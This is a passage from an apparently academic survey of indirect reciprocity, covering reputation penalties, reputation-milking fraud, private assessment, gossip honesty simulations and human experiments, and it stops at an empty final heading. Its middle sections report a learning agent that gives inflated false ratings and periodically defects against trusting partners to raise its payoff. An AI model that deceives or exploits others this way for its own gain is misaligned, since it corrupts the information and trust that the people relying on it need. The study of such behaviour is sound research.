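With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, V is 0.9 × 4.1/0.19, or about 19.4. An ordinary refusal saves the agent 1 but loses it 19.4, so the agent helps. But if honouring one particular transaction would cost the agent 25, refusing leaves it 5.6 better off, even though nobody will ever help it again.

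Permanent exclusion is a severe penalty, and one mistake is enough to trigger it. Under more forgiving rules, an offender can restore its standing by helping the next time it is a donor, so by refusing once it loses only the one benefit it would have received in between, worth γb.

| γ | Value lost under permanent exclusion | Value lost if one good deed restores standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
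| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 19.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 199.5 | 4.95 |

Both rules deter ordinary refusals under the same condition, γ ≥ c/b, but they differ greatly in how large a temptation they can deter. A patient agent has a great deal to lose under permanent exclusion, whereas even the most patient agent never loses more than b under the forgiving rule. A community that forgives quickly is therefore safe only if no transaction is much larger than usual.

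This explains a common kind of fraud, in which a seller deals honestly in small items for months and then takes payment for expensive ones that it never ships. The seller can profit even while it is honest, since each small deal brings in more than it costs. During those months its record is identical to that of a seller who will never cheat, because both face the same incentives until a large enough transaction comes along. If larger deals go only to agents with long records, a good reputation gives an agent both the temptation to cheat and the trust it needs to do so. An agent that can return under a new name loses even less by cheating.

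The threshold falls as an agent's planned exit approaches. If an agent plans to leave right after its kth future turn as recipient, and b = 5 and c = 1, its reputation is worth 5k − (k − 1), or 4k + 1, ignoring discounting. With three such turns left, its reputation is worth 13, so it will honour a transaction that costs it 10, but with two left the value falls to 9 and it will not. Partners who know the agent's record but not its plans cannot tell which situation they face.

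Scoring systems that average past ratings weaken the penalty further. One betrayal lowers the score of a seller with 99 perfect ratings from 100% to 99%, and that of a newcomer with four perfect ratings from 100% to 80%. The established seller usually has more to lose from exclusion, but a single betrayal does not lead to it.

### Why opportunists imitate honest agents

People cooperate even in games with a known last round, although reasoning backward from that round suggests they shouldn't. Economists found the same puzzle with a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. Fighting an entrant with low prices loses the store money in that market but might deter later entrants. If there is a known last market, backward reasoning implies that the store never fights. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this changes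 if entrants think there is even a small chance that the store is a type that always fights. An ordinary store then fights early entrants to maintain that suspicion, and gives in only near the end.

Even a very small suspicion that the store is a committed fighter can deter entrants. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if entrants stay out whenever they expect at least an even chance of a fight, they need to assign this possibility a probability of only (1/2)ⁿ to be deterred when n markets remain. A suspicion of 1% deters everyone until six markets are left.

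The same logic applies if the store is an agent that may honour or betray its partners' trust. If a few agents are honest, every opportunist has a reason to behave like them for most of a long game and betray partners towards the end. Partners may understand this and still be right to trust early on. Building up a reputation and then exploiting it can therefore be equilibrium behaviour even when nobody is naive.

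In these models, later partners see exactly what the agent did. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that if partners see only noisy evidence of an agent's actions, the agent cannot forever maintain a reputation for behaviour it would not otherwise find worthwhile. A single lapse can pass for bad luck, so a trusted agent has a reason to lapse now and then. Over a long record the lapses form a pattern, and partners eventually learn what kind of agent it is. This protects them in the long run, but the theorem does not give a general limit on their losses before then.

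### Learning through other agents' assessments

So far the agent has known exactly how observers will react to a refusal, but in a real rating system it would have to learn this. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, built a learner that does so from public data. In their donation game, the donor gives any amount from 0 to 1, and each unit given lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. The recipient then adds a rating from 0 to 1 to the donor's public record. Nobody tells the learner what a high rating means. One of its neural networks sets how much it gives and another sets how it rates others, and it trains both purely to increase its own payoff.

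This is hard because an agent's actions affect its own reward through other agents' later decisions. When A gives to B, B rates A, and C later uses that rating to decide how much to give A. A's rating of D affects how C treats D, which affects how D rates C, which affects what A does when it meets C. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries actions and tracks changes in its reward, but a change that arrives so late and by so many paths is hard to distinguish from noise.

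Lin and colleagues' learner calculates the effect instead. It first plays against the other agents and records their gifts and ratings. It then fits a small model of how each opponent gives and another of how each opponent rates. Next, it replays the same sequence of meetings with these models in place of the opponents and calculates how small changes to its own networks would change its total payoff. It adjusts the networks in the direction that increases the payoff, then plays again.

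For the shortest route, let a be A's gift to B, σ the rating B gives A, s the reputation that results, and g what C then gives A. If θ stands for the adjustable settings of A's giving network, the chain rule gives

dg/dθ = (∂g/∂s) × (∂s/∂σ) × (∂σ/∂a) × (∂a/∂θ).

From right to left, the factors are how the settings change A's gift, how the gift changes B's rating, how the rating changes A's reputation, and how that reputation changes C's gift. The learner multiplies their product by b and compares it with the cost of the larger gift. Suppose B's rating equals the gift, a reputation is the average of the last ten ratings, and C gives in proportion to reputation. With b = 10 and c = 1, giving one more unit costs A 1 and brings in 10 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 on each later turn as recipient for as long as the rating counts. From the second such turn on, A's total gain from the gift exceeds its cost.

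Longer routes exist because reputations influence one another. When j meets i, j decides how much to give by looking at i's reputation, and i's rating of that decision changes j's reputation. The paper's central equation adds up every route from one reputation to another:

dsⱼ/dsᵢ = ∂sⱼ/∂sᵢ + Σₖ (∂sⱼ/∂sₖ) × (dsₖ/dsᵢ).

The total effect of i's reputation on j's is the direct effect plus the effects that pass through each third agent k. Each of these indirect effects is a product whose last factor is itself a total effect, so repeated substitution gives a sum over all possible paths. Automatic differentiation software computes this sum in a single pass. Lin and colleagues call the resulting slope the reciprocity gradient.

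The main test had one cooperative opponent, who gave more when it or the recipient had a good reputation, and one who never gave. To do well, the learner had to help selectively and also rate selectively, because the cooperative opponent gave less when its own reputation was poor. The learner earned 2.225 per interaction in 20 runs, 99% of the 2.25 it would get from full cooperation with the cooperative opponent and no dealings with the other. It learned to give only to recipients above a certain reputation, and to rate generous donors well and stingy ones badly.

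Three standard methods that learn from sampled rewards (DPG, DDPG and TD3) reached only 69% to 80%. In all ten runs of each, the networks settled on the same response whoever they faced. The paper describes this response inconsistently, as almost no giving in one place and as constant giving in another.

The 99% comes from games in which the same pairs met repeatedly, so direct reciprocity contributed to it. When each agent acted as donor to each of the others only once, which is closer to indirect reciprocity, the learner's payoff fell to about 80%, compared with 69% for the best standard method. The learner still chose whom to help in most runs, but its ratings no longer depended on what the donor had done.

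### What the learner did with its ratings

Some of Lin and colleagues' results bear on whether ratings are honest, though they did not set out to test this. In one set of runs, opponents rated donors only by the size of their gifts, as in image scoring, and the learner could change only how it rated others. It learned to rate everyone close to the top, including donors who had given nothing. The inflated reputations made the others more generous, including to the learner. These false ratings also remove the information that other donors need to avoid defectors.

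Against opponents who rated by simple standing or stern judging, the learner's ratings stayed close to the donor's actual gift. Against a mixed pair, one of whom gave generously only while its own reputation was high, the learner exaggerated the difference between generous and stingy donors in most runs. No reported result shows the learner gaining by giving a generous donor a bad rating, but this is weak evidence of safety because agents in these games gained little from a rival's bad reputation. Lin and colleagues also judge the learner by its own payoff, so it remains unclear how much its false praise harmed the others.

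An agent has less power to steer others through ratings as the group grows, because it supplies only one of the many ratings that each opponent receives. When the learner controlled only the ratings it gave and faced about equal numbers of these praise-sensitive cooperators and defectors, it earned 1.20 per interaction in a group of three but between 0.58 and 0.96 in groups of 5 to 30.

The experiments cover a single learner facing opponents whose rules never change. Lin and colleagues leave open what would happen in a population of such learners, where each would be modelling others that were also changing.

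### Acting on the majority's opinion

Anticipating judgment can also limit the damage that disagreements do under private assessment. *We both think you did wrong* (Krellner and Han, 2023) studies how such disagreements arise and spread. Their earlier paper, *Putting oneself in everybody's shoes* (2020), proposes a remedy they call pleasing, in which the donor ignores its own opinion of the recipient and does what others expect of it. If most people think the recipient is good, the donor helps, even if it privately disagrees.

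The reason this protects the donor follows from a model in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022). Let p be the share of the population that thinks the recipient is good. Under stern judging, and ignoring errors, a share p of observers approves if the donor helps and a share 1 − p approves if it refuses. A donor who acts on its own opinion, which is good with probability p, can expect approval from p² + (1 − p)² of observers. At p = 0.7 that is 58%, while a donor who acts on the majority opinion gets 70%. The table gives the same calculation for two rules and two recipients.

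| Rule | Share who think the recipient is good | Approval if the donor acts on its own opinion | Approval if it follows the majority | Approval if it always helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 70% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Stern judging | 30% | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| Simple standing | 70% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple standing | 30% | 79% | 70% | 100% |

Asking even a few people helps. A donor who follows the majority of three random opinions gets 61% approval in the first row instead of 58%. *Pleasing Enhances Indirect Reciprocity-Based Cooperation Under Private Assessment* (2022) reports that pleasing restores cooperation under most strategies when assessment is private, and that it works even when donors consult only a few others and when consulting them has a cost. Some of the leading eight sustain a fair amount of cooperation even without pleasing.

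Whether pleasing observers helps the whole population depends on the assessment rule. In the equations of Morsky and colleagues, if every donor follows the majority, the share of players in good standing rises from 88% to 98% under simple standing, matching the share under public assessment, but stays at 50% under stern judging. Under simple standing, observers approve of help whatever they think of the recipient, so a donor who helps gains good standing with nearly everyone, regardless of their earlier opinions of the donor. Under stern judging, following the majority only slows the spread of disagreements.

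Pleasing has drawbacks that these averages don't show. A donor who has seen a popular player cheat will help that player anyway, so what the donor saw never influences anyone. Pleasing also gives the majority's opinion more power, because a false rumour that convinces just over half the population determines what every pleaser does.

Other remedies leave the donor free to follow its own opinion. In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, Radzvilavicius et al. model observers who judge an act from the donor's point of view. This practice raises cooperation and can itself evolve and remain stable. A donor who honestly refuses someone it considers bad then keeps its good reputation. But if agents can lie, a donor could claim to have thought badly of anyone it did not want to help. *Indirect reciprocity with private assessments* (2024), a thesis from Teesside University, describes another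 approach, in which people judge one another only on whether they keep their promises to help.

### When prediction turns into exploitation

The last row of the table shows that following the majority differs from maximising approval. Under simple standing, helping always earns the most approval, even when most people know the recipient to be a defector. An agent that cared only about its reputation would therefore help defectors, and a population of such agents would bring back the problem that justified refusals were meant to solve. Predicting judgments supports cooperation when the best-rewarded acts also sustain it, which under simple standing means helping good recipients and refusing bad ones. Pleasing achieves this because the donor uses the prediction to decide whom to help, whereas a selfish planner uses it to decide what it can do without being judged badly.

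For such a planner, better prediction weakens deterrence even if observers stay just as vigilant. Suppose that observers condemn about half of all refusals. An agent with the reputation worth 19.4 that knows only this average expects to lose 9.7 by refusing and save 1, so it always helps. Now suppose that observers are certain to condemn half of the possible refusals and have only a 2% chance of condemning the rest, for instance because the rule excuses them or the evidence is ambiguous. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart expects to lose only about 0.4 by a refusal of the second kind, so it always refuses in those cases. The hypocrites of the previous section used the same tactic but relied on a single fact, whether anyone was watching. An agent with a model of how observers judge can also use it when everybody sees the act.

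Lin and colleagues' learner did exploit its partners in one experiment, which replaced the donation game with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and defecting against a cooperator paid 5 and left the cooperator with nothing. The learner's opponents followed stern judging. It averaged 3.62 per round by periodically defecting against partners in good standing and collecting the 5 before their ratings reflected the defection. Only defecting against a cooperator pays more than 3, so the learner must have done this in at least 31% of its rounds.

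The payoffs probably explain much of this. In the donation game, with b = 10 and c = 1, the learner gained 1 by refusing to donate and lost 10 if a partner later refused to donate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gained 2 by defecting against a cooperator and lost 3 or 4 if a partner later defected. The learner was no more disposed to cheat in one game than in the other, since it maximised its own payoff in both, but in the prisoner's dilemma a bad rating reduced its later payoff by less relative to the gain from earning one.

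## False reports about others, and what keeps reports honest

The agents in the previous two sections manipulated their own reputations by choosing when to help. But in a large population, most of what an agent knows about a stranger comes from gossip, and agents can manipulate that too. Someone who slanders a rival or praises an accomplice changes how third parties treat that person, and gives up far less than c to do it. The condition q > c/b implies that cooperation fails if too many reports are false, but it doesn't explain why reports would be true.

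### Simulations in which speakers can lie

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) adds lying to a 2009 model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak. Each of 100 players keeps a private list of everyone else's reputations. A donor can help, which lowers its own payoff by 1, refuse, or punish, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and the recipient's by 4. When players gossip between games, a randomly chosen listener asks a randomly chosen speaker about a third player and adopts whatever opinion the speaker reports. In the 2009 model, speakers made occasional mistakes but never lied, and enough gossip kept opinions aligned.

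Számadó and colleagues gave each speaker one of four signalling strategies and let these evolve alongside the players' behaviour as donors.

| Signalling strategy | Report on a player the speaker thinks is good | Report on a player the speaker thinks is bad | Who benefits or suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | good | bad | Helpers receive help and defectors do not |
| Always praise | good | good | Defectors receive help |
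| Always condemn | bad | bad | Helpers lose help |
| Invert | bad | good | Helpers lose help and defectors receive it |

At the start, 80% of players were honest and the rest had random signalling strategies. Similarly, 80% of players began as discriminators, who helped good recipients. Discriminators refused to help bad recipients under simple standing and stern judging, and punished them under image scoring and shunning. For each of these four assessment rules, Számadó and colleagues ran 1,700 simulations, 100 at each of 17 values of b between 1 and 5, with c = 1. They counted a run as collapsed once the original discriminators had disappeared and cooperation had fallen below 5%. The table gives the number of runs in which cooperation survived for 10,000 generations.

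| Assessment rule | 80% honest at the start | 90% honest at the start | 80% honest, punishment costs the recipient 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 | not run |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 | not run |

Cooperation collapsed in 6,613 of the 6,800 runs (97%) that started 80% honest. Players who never helped anyone were usually the most common type at the end.

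### How many wrong reputations cooperation can tolerate

Let μ be the share of reputations that are wrong. A player who deserves a good reputation then has one with probability 1 − μ, and a player who deserves a bad one has a good one anyway with probability μ. Behaving well therefore raises a player's chance of being considered good by (1 − μ) − μ, which gives

q = 1 − 2μ.

If no reputations are wrong, q is 1. If half of them are wrong, q is 0, because a reputation then carries no more information than a coin toss. Putting this into q > c/b shows that cooperation needs

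μ < (1 − c/b)/2.

With b = 5 and c = 1, up to 40% of reputations can be wrong before helping stops being worthwhile. The limit falls to 25% at b = 2 and to 10% at b = 1.25. At b = 1, the lowest value in the simulations, helping creates no surplus, so cooperation cannot survive even with perfect information. This applies to 100 of each rule's 1,700 runs.

A minority of liars can push a population past the 40% limit because honest players repeat what they have heard. Suppose that 98% of players correctly think someone is good, that 20% of speakers invert their opinions, and that every player adopts the report of one random speaker. The share who think the person is good falls to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 79%. It falls to 67% after a second round of gossip, 60% after a third and 56% after a fourth, when 44% of players are wrong even though only 20% lie.

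More generally, if a share x of players holds an opinion and a share d of speakers invert, one round changes x by d(1 − 2x) on average. This lowers x when it is above one half and raises it when it is below, so even a few inverters pull opinion towards an even split unless new observations pull it back. Számadó and colleagues argue similarly that the rarer opinion tends to spread whether or not it is true.

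### Why lying spreads without paying

Speakers in this model neither gain nor lose by what they report, so natural selection has no effect on honesty, and the number of liars changes only through chance and mutation. Three of the four signalling strategies are dishonest, so random change in a population that starts out 80% honest mostly reduces honesty. At the end of the simulations, the mix of signalling strategies looked random. Honesty can last only if all the dishonest strategies happen to die out while they are still rare. A larger b lets cooperation tolerate more errors, which may delay the collapse but does not stop the drift.

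Recipients in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues have the same indifference, and they report truthfully because lying would not benefit them. That is enough for an equilibrium, which requires only that nobody would gain by changing strategy. But an evolving population also needs something to restore honesty after a few players start lying, and here nothing does.

### What the collapse depends on

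Számadó and colleagues conclude that the collapse is independent of the assessment rule and of the values of b and c. Their results support a weaker claim. No rule saved more than about 7% of runs, so none of them solves the problem. But simple standing and shunning account for 185 of the 187 surviving runs with an 80% honest start, which is far too lopsided to be chance. Cooperation also lasted longer under these two rules, and under simple standing it lasted much longer when b was high. (One passage of their discussion lists simple standing among the rules that collapse quickly, but the survival figures contradict it, and the description fits stern judging.)

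They attribute the difference to how the rules judge donors who meet a bad recipient. Simple standing approves of these donors whatever they do, and shunning condemns them whatever they do, so false information affects the verdict less. This explanation fits stern judging, under which a false report about a recipient reverses the verdict on the donor. It fits image scoring less well, because that rule ignores the recipient's reputation. Image scoring probably failed at least partly because it penalises justified punishment.

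The simulations can't settle this. They combined two of the rules with punishment and the other two with refusal, so a difference between rules may come from the sanctions. All three scenarios allowed lying, so we also don't know how many runs would have collapsed if all speakers had been honest. Survival is a weak measure of success, because a run could count as surviving with cooperation not far above 5% and would still be subject to drift afterwards.

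Much more depends on the listeners, who believe every report, even when it contradicts what they saw themselves. They never learn to distrust a speaker, so lying never reduces a liar's influence. Számadó and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the standard theory, in which the population is very large, partners are random and any two players meet at most once. Under those conditions a listener has little chance to check a report. Even if someone catches a liar, everyone else hears about it through another report, which may also be false.

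That is a fair criticism of the idealised theory, but people in a village or an office meet repeatedly and know who is talking. In an earlier model by Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), defectors lied about their own records. Cooperative players could resist them if players interacted often enough to compare rumours with experience. With too few interactions, the defectors spread. Számadó and colleagues accept that reputation can work in practice, but argue that honesty then needs an explanation from outside the standard theory. They name three candidates: the speaker and listener share an interest, lies are costly, or listeners can check what they hear.

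### Errors and bias that nobody chooses

In other simulations, cooperation survives a lot of unreliable gossip. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, trace the disagreement to how modellers represent falsehood. Reputation can withstand a fixed rate of error but is vulnerable to strategic lying. By the formula above, cooperation is safe indefinitely in a population with μ fixed at 30% and b = 5, but not in one where μ starts at 5% and can rise.

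Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, study errors of the fixed kind. Players judge donors privately, then gossip for a while before the next round of games. The model reduces to private assessment with no gossip and to public assessment with unlimited gossip. A critical amount between these extremes makes opinions similar enough to sustain cooperation. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, derive the same threshold from a more general theory.

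According to a SciTechDaily summary of the work, players need to gossip for longer to stabilise cooperation if gossip introduces random errors that favour neither good nor bad reputations. Biased gossip can either help or hurt, depending partly on its direction. A bias towards praise protects helpers from false accusations but also protects defectors, while a bias towards blame exposes both groups. In a John Templeton Foundation article, Plotkin describes a tension between the agreement that gossip creates and the accuracy it may lose. Since no speaker in this model benefits from the bias, the model can show how much distortion a community can tolerate, but not whether speakers would stay within that limit.

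### Whose interests a report serves

Speakers are rarely as indifferent as they are in the 2016 model. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, analyse a gossiper who has a stake in what happens to both the listener and the target of the gossip. They call this stake fitness interdependence. It is positive if the gossiper does better when the other person does better, as with relatives or teammates, and negative between rivals. If V_L and V_T are the gossiper's stakes in the listener and the target, and E_L and E_T are the payoffs those two receive, the gossiper's own payoff is

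V_L × E_L + V_T × E_T.

The gossiper knows whether the target is a cooperator or a defector, the listener believes whatever it hears, and the listener and target then play a single game. In the donation game, with the listener as donor, a good report makes the listener lose c and the target gain b. A good report is worth V_T × b − V_L × c to the gossiper, who should give one if this amount is positive and a bad report if it is negative. The table shows this calculation for b = 5 and c = 1.

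| Stake in the listener | Stake in the target | Gossiper's gain if the listener helps | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | good |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.25 | bad |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 | bad |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | good |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either |

This calculation doesn't include the target's conduct. Wu and colleagues give separate conditions for honesty about cooperators and about defectors, but in the donation game one is the exact reverse of the other. A gossiper with equal stakes in both people therefore praises defectors as readily as helpers, and a rival of the target condemns both. The last row shows the same indifference that let lying drift in the 2016 simulations. So a stake in other people's payoffs gives gossipers a reason to care what they report, but in a single donation game it doesn't make the reports informative.

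This changes when the listener can use the truth. In a stag hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate and the best reply to a defector is to defect, so a gossiper who cares only about the listener should be honest about both. Indirect reciprocity may work somewhat like this over a longer period. Under stern judging, for example, a listener loses standing by unknowingly helping someone others know to be a defector, so a friend would have a reason to warn them. The model leaves out such later consequences.

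Wu and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that does not require knowing the exact payoffs. A gossiper should be honest if the truth would help those in whom the gossiper has a positive stake and harm those in whom the stake is negative, and should lie if the truth would harm the first group and help the second. They tabulate sixteen combinations of game and stakes. The gossiper should be honest in four and lie in another four, and the right choice in the other eight depends on the size of the stakes and payoffs.

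A different stake, the cooperation that gossipers receive, explains why people gossip at all. In the simulations in *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (Pan et al., 2024), agents cooperate with gossipers because gossipers spread reputations. Gossipers therefore do well and multiply, which keeps the reputation system going. Stanford CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* adds that agents who cooperated only with non-gossipers tended to abandon that strategy. This rewards people for gossiping, but less clearly for telling the truth. Dana Nau, one of the researchers, told Maryland Today that gossip is useful for choosing partners if the information is honest. People have a reason to treat a gossiper well only if the gossiper's account of them depends on how they behave. That may keep gossipers honest about their own partners, but they can still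 slander rivals they never deal with.

An agent with a stake in the outcome can even benefit from lying, as the learner built by Lin and colleagues did by inflating other agents' ratings.

### Checking with a second source

A listener who distrusts one speaker can ask others. Suppose 30% of reports are false and the listener follows the majority of three independent speakers. The majority is wrong only if at least two speakers give false reports, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. By the formula above, q rises from 0.40 to 0.57, which is enough to restore cooperation if, say, b = 2 and c = 1. But if 60% of reports are false, following the majority raises the error rate to 65%. Asking three speakers is also no better than asking one if all three heard the story from the same liar.

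It is hard to get reports that are both independent and easy to check. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, point out that accounts of the same person are easy to compare in a closed circle, where one's contacts know each other. Contacts who do not know each other are more likely to supply independent information, but fewer of them will know the person in question.

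Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested cross-checking on 234 students in Budapest. The students played prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Each player earned 1,500 forints if both cooperated and 500 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2,000 and the cooperator nothing. After five rounds, the students could send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players and give everyone a private trust score from 0 to 100.

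To create a motive for slander, the experimenters assigned each student five rivals. Students gained money for each point their average score was above their rivals' average, and lost money for each point below it, at 20 forints a point in the high-competition sessions and 2 in the others. In one condition, listeners could request a second opinion about the same person. In another, meant to imitate social bonding, they could send a message back to whoever had just gossiped to them. In the control condition, the second message went to someone new and could be about someone new.

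Students did send more negative messages about their rivals. Cross-checking removed this bias when competition was weak but not when it was strong, which is when the motive to lie was greatest. It also didn't raise cooperation. Students cooperated 41.8% of the time in the control condition, 40.3% with bonding and 30.9% with cross-checking.

Several things may have gone wrong. A second opinion about one person replaces a first opinion about another, so students learned about fewer people. They also used only 74% of their opportunities to gossip, compared with 95% in the control condition, were less willing to praise players they trusted, and often received contradictory messages. But each combination of mechanism and competition ran in only two sessions, so some of the 11-point gap may reflect who happened to attend. The bonding condition was also a weak test, as Samu and Takács acknowledge,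 because exchanging emoticons with a stranger does not create a friendship. Bonding did make students respond more strongly to praise, but that helps only if the praise is accurate.

Reputations in this experiment were informative despite the slander. In every condition, students who had cooperated more in earlier rounds received more cooperation from others. Yet cooperation fell from 52% in the round when gossip began to 30% in the last round. So reports can be honest enough to identify cooperators and still fail to sustain cooperation, at least at these payoffs.

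### Motives, silence and the choice of partners

A speaker can mislead without lying by reporting only some of what happened. The 2016 model does not allow this, since every speaker must answer. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) simulates three kinds of gossiper, each of whom tells its current partner about its previous one. Pro-social gossipers report truthfully whether that partner cooperated. Pro-self gossipers always report a defection, to make others look worse. Emotion-venting gossipers complain truthfully about defectors but say nothing about cooperators.

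The agents also learned from their own encounters, so Testori and colleagues could compare cooperation with gossip to cooperation based on first-hand experience alone. When partners met at random and agents began with about a 50% chance of cooperating, pro-social gossip made no significant difference to cooperation, and the other two kinds reduced it. Venting reduced it even though every statement was true, because listeners heard only about defections and came to think badly of everyone.

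Even complete and honest reports helped only in a population that was already cooperative. Testori and colleagues mixed agents that started with about a 70% chance of cooperating with agents that started at about 30%. Pro-social gossip increased cooperation when the more cooperative agents were the majority and reduced it when they were the minority. Gossip told agents more about each other, and among defectors most of that information was bad. Agents responded to a bad reputation by defecting, which led to more bad reports.

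Slander did the most damage among lenient agents, who ignore the first three signs that someone has defected, to allow for honest mistakes, and then stop cooperating with that agent for good. They count a report the same as their own experience, so a fixed number of false reports can make them stop cooperating with an agent who has never defected.

When agents could choose their partners, cooperation rose from 15–25% to 85–90%, with only small differences between the kinds of gossip. Partner choice depends on how agents rank. Pro-self gossipers slander cooperators and defectors alike, so their lies probably lower everyone's score without changing the ranking much. A liar who targeted only the best-regarded agents might do more harm. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016), Giardini and Vilone also found that partner choice can drive out defectors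 despite unreliable messages. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues found that this held even when half the population cheats, in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021).

These results are less reassuring about strangers. In Testori and colleagues' model, agents who can choose their partners change them much less often than agents matched at random, so they rely increasingly on their own experience of each other, which is closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity. The agents' motives are also fixed. Testori and colleagues leave open whether pro-social gossipers would survive if motives could evolve, as honesty did not in the 2016 study.

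### What people report when lying could pay

People are nearly as trusting in everyday life as the listeners in the 2016 model. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) texted 309 people in the Netherlands four times a day for ten days to ask about gossip they had recently sent or received, and collected 5,284 reports. Participants considered 63% of the gossip they received "definitely true", and the average rating was 6.37 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were slightly more sceptical when the sender had a conflict of interest with the target or with them. Hearing the same thing from more sources did not make them more likely to believe it, but ratings this high had little room to increase.

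The study can't show whether this trust was justified, because nobody checked the gossip against the facts, and participants may have been reluctant to report their own lies. Everyday gossip seems safer than gossip in the model, though, because about three quarters of the gossip in the study was first-hand, which left honest people less opportunity to pass on someone else's lie.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can compare reports with what happened. Participants mostly don't lie when they have no particular reason to. Testori and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which 75% of messages were truthful, 7% were false and 18% were unclear. They also describe trust games by Fonseca and Peters in which trust and cooperation suffered when the experimenters distorted messages but not when participants did, apparently because most participants exaggerated to punish defectors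 or help the listener. When Peters and Fonseca later made gossipers and listeners compete, lies became twice as common, but trust did not noticeably decline.

Competition can also make some people more likely targets of lies. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020), students rated each other after playing prisoner's dilemmas. In some sessions they could give everyone top marks, while in others they had a fixed number of points to distribute. The scores were either symbolic or worth money. Messages generally matched what senders had seen, but when points were both scarce and worth money, well-regarded players attracted more negative gossip than in the other sessions. These players' reputations most need protecting if reputation is to reward cooperation. Yet this was also the only condition in which introducing gossip significantly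 raised cooperation, from 21% to 33%, and the increase did not last.

Giardini, Vilone and colleagues found the opposite tendency among 160 students in Valencia. Twice, groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game and then had five minutes to send messages about who cooperated. In a final game with higher stakes, two randomly chosen leaders picked their own teams. In half the sessions, only the team that contributed more was paid for that game, which gave leaders a strong reason to pick cooperators and everyone else a reason to appear cooperative.

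Of the messages that began "I know that", 62% were truthful and 22% were false. The other 16% were about people the sender had never played with. Competition hardly changed the share of false messages, which was 22.5% with it and 21.2% without. But in the competitive sessions, students who contributed more also sent a larger share of truthful messages. Giardini and colleagues argue that cooperators have already contributed to earn their good reputation, and lose the benefit if nobody can tell them from defectors. Over all sessions, however, a student's contributions explain only about 6% of the variation in truthfulness.

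The experiments found different effects of competition because they rewarded different things. In the Budapest experiments, students with paid scores gained when a competitor's score fell. In Valencia, a student who reached the final team gained from having teammates who contributed, so the students spreading information benefited when it was accurate. This fits the analysis of Wu and colleagues, in which the effect of competition on honesty depends on who is competing with whom.

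### What a lie costs the liar

Where interests conflict, the remaining way to keep speakers honest is to make lying expensive. If a lie gains the liar g, and others discover it with probability p and then impose a loss L, honesty pays if

p × L > g.

In the 2016 simulations g was zero, so in principle any penalty would have favoured honesty, though in a population of 100, chance could outweigh a very small one. Real liars can gain much more. The gossiper in the third row of the table on stakes gains 3 by keeping a listener from helping a rival. If one lie in ten is discovered, the loss from being caught must exceed 30 to deter the lie. A good reputation was worth only 19.4 to the patient agent of the previous section, so even permanent exclusion would not be enough. If one in five is discovered, the loss only has to exceed 15, and permanent exclusion would deter the lie.

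The cost has to fall on lies, not on reports in general. Számadó and colleagues cite a model by Suzuki and Kimura (2013) in which even a small cost of building reputations stopped a reputation system from evolving, and cooperation collapsed. Retaliation has a similar defect, because someone accused of cheating may strike back even if the accusation is true. People seem to take this into account. Participants in the study by Dores Cruz and colleagues valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with at 71 out of 100 on average and with the target at 48, and the gap was wider when the gossip concerned a broken norm. Bad news therefore tends to stay among friends, which protects the speaker but keeps the warning from strangers who may need it.

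A more selective penalty is to stop believing liars. In the experiment by Samu and Takács, a negative message lowered the target's score more when the sender had a better reputation, and had little or no effect when the sender's reputation was bad. Unlike the credulous listeners of 2016, these listeners discounted some messages, but this punishes senders for being generally disliked or uncooperative rather than for lying. A trusted player who slanders someone for the first time has the most influence. Detecting lies may not be enough either, since Fonseca and Peters reported in 2021 that people are good at spotting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty.

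Speakers can also avoid blame by attributing a report to someone else. The Valencia students had to begin every message with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that". A message counted as false if it changed what the sender had last heard about the target. Of the messages attributed to someone else, 39% were false, compared with 22% of those that claimed direct knowledge. Nobody could be punished for lying in this experiment, so the students may have been following a habit from ordinary life. Still, a penalty for false reports will miss many liars if they can attribute their claims to a source that nobody can identify.

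## Forged records, discarded identities and fake ratings

People who gossip have to convince listeners, who may have heard otherwise from someone else. Many online systems replace gossip with a score stored under each agent's name, which everyone reads but few can check. An agent can then alter its score, abandon its name or write its own ratings without having to persuade anyone. How often agents do this depends largely on how much money or effort it takes compared with what they gain from a better score.

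### Paying to look cooperative

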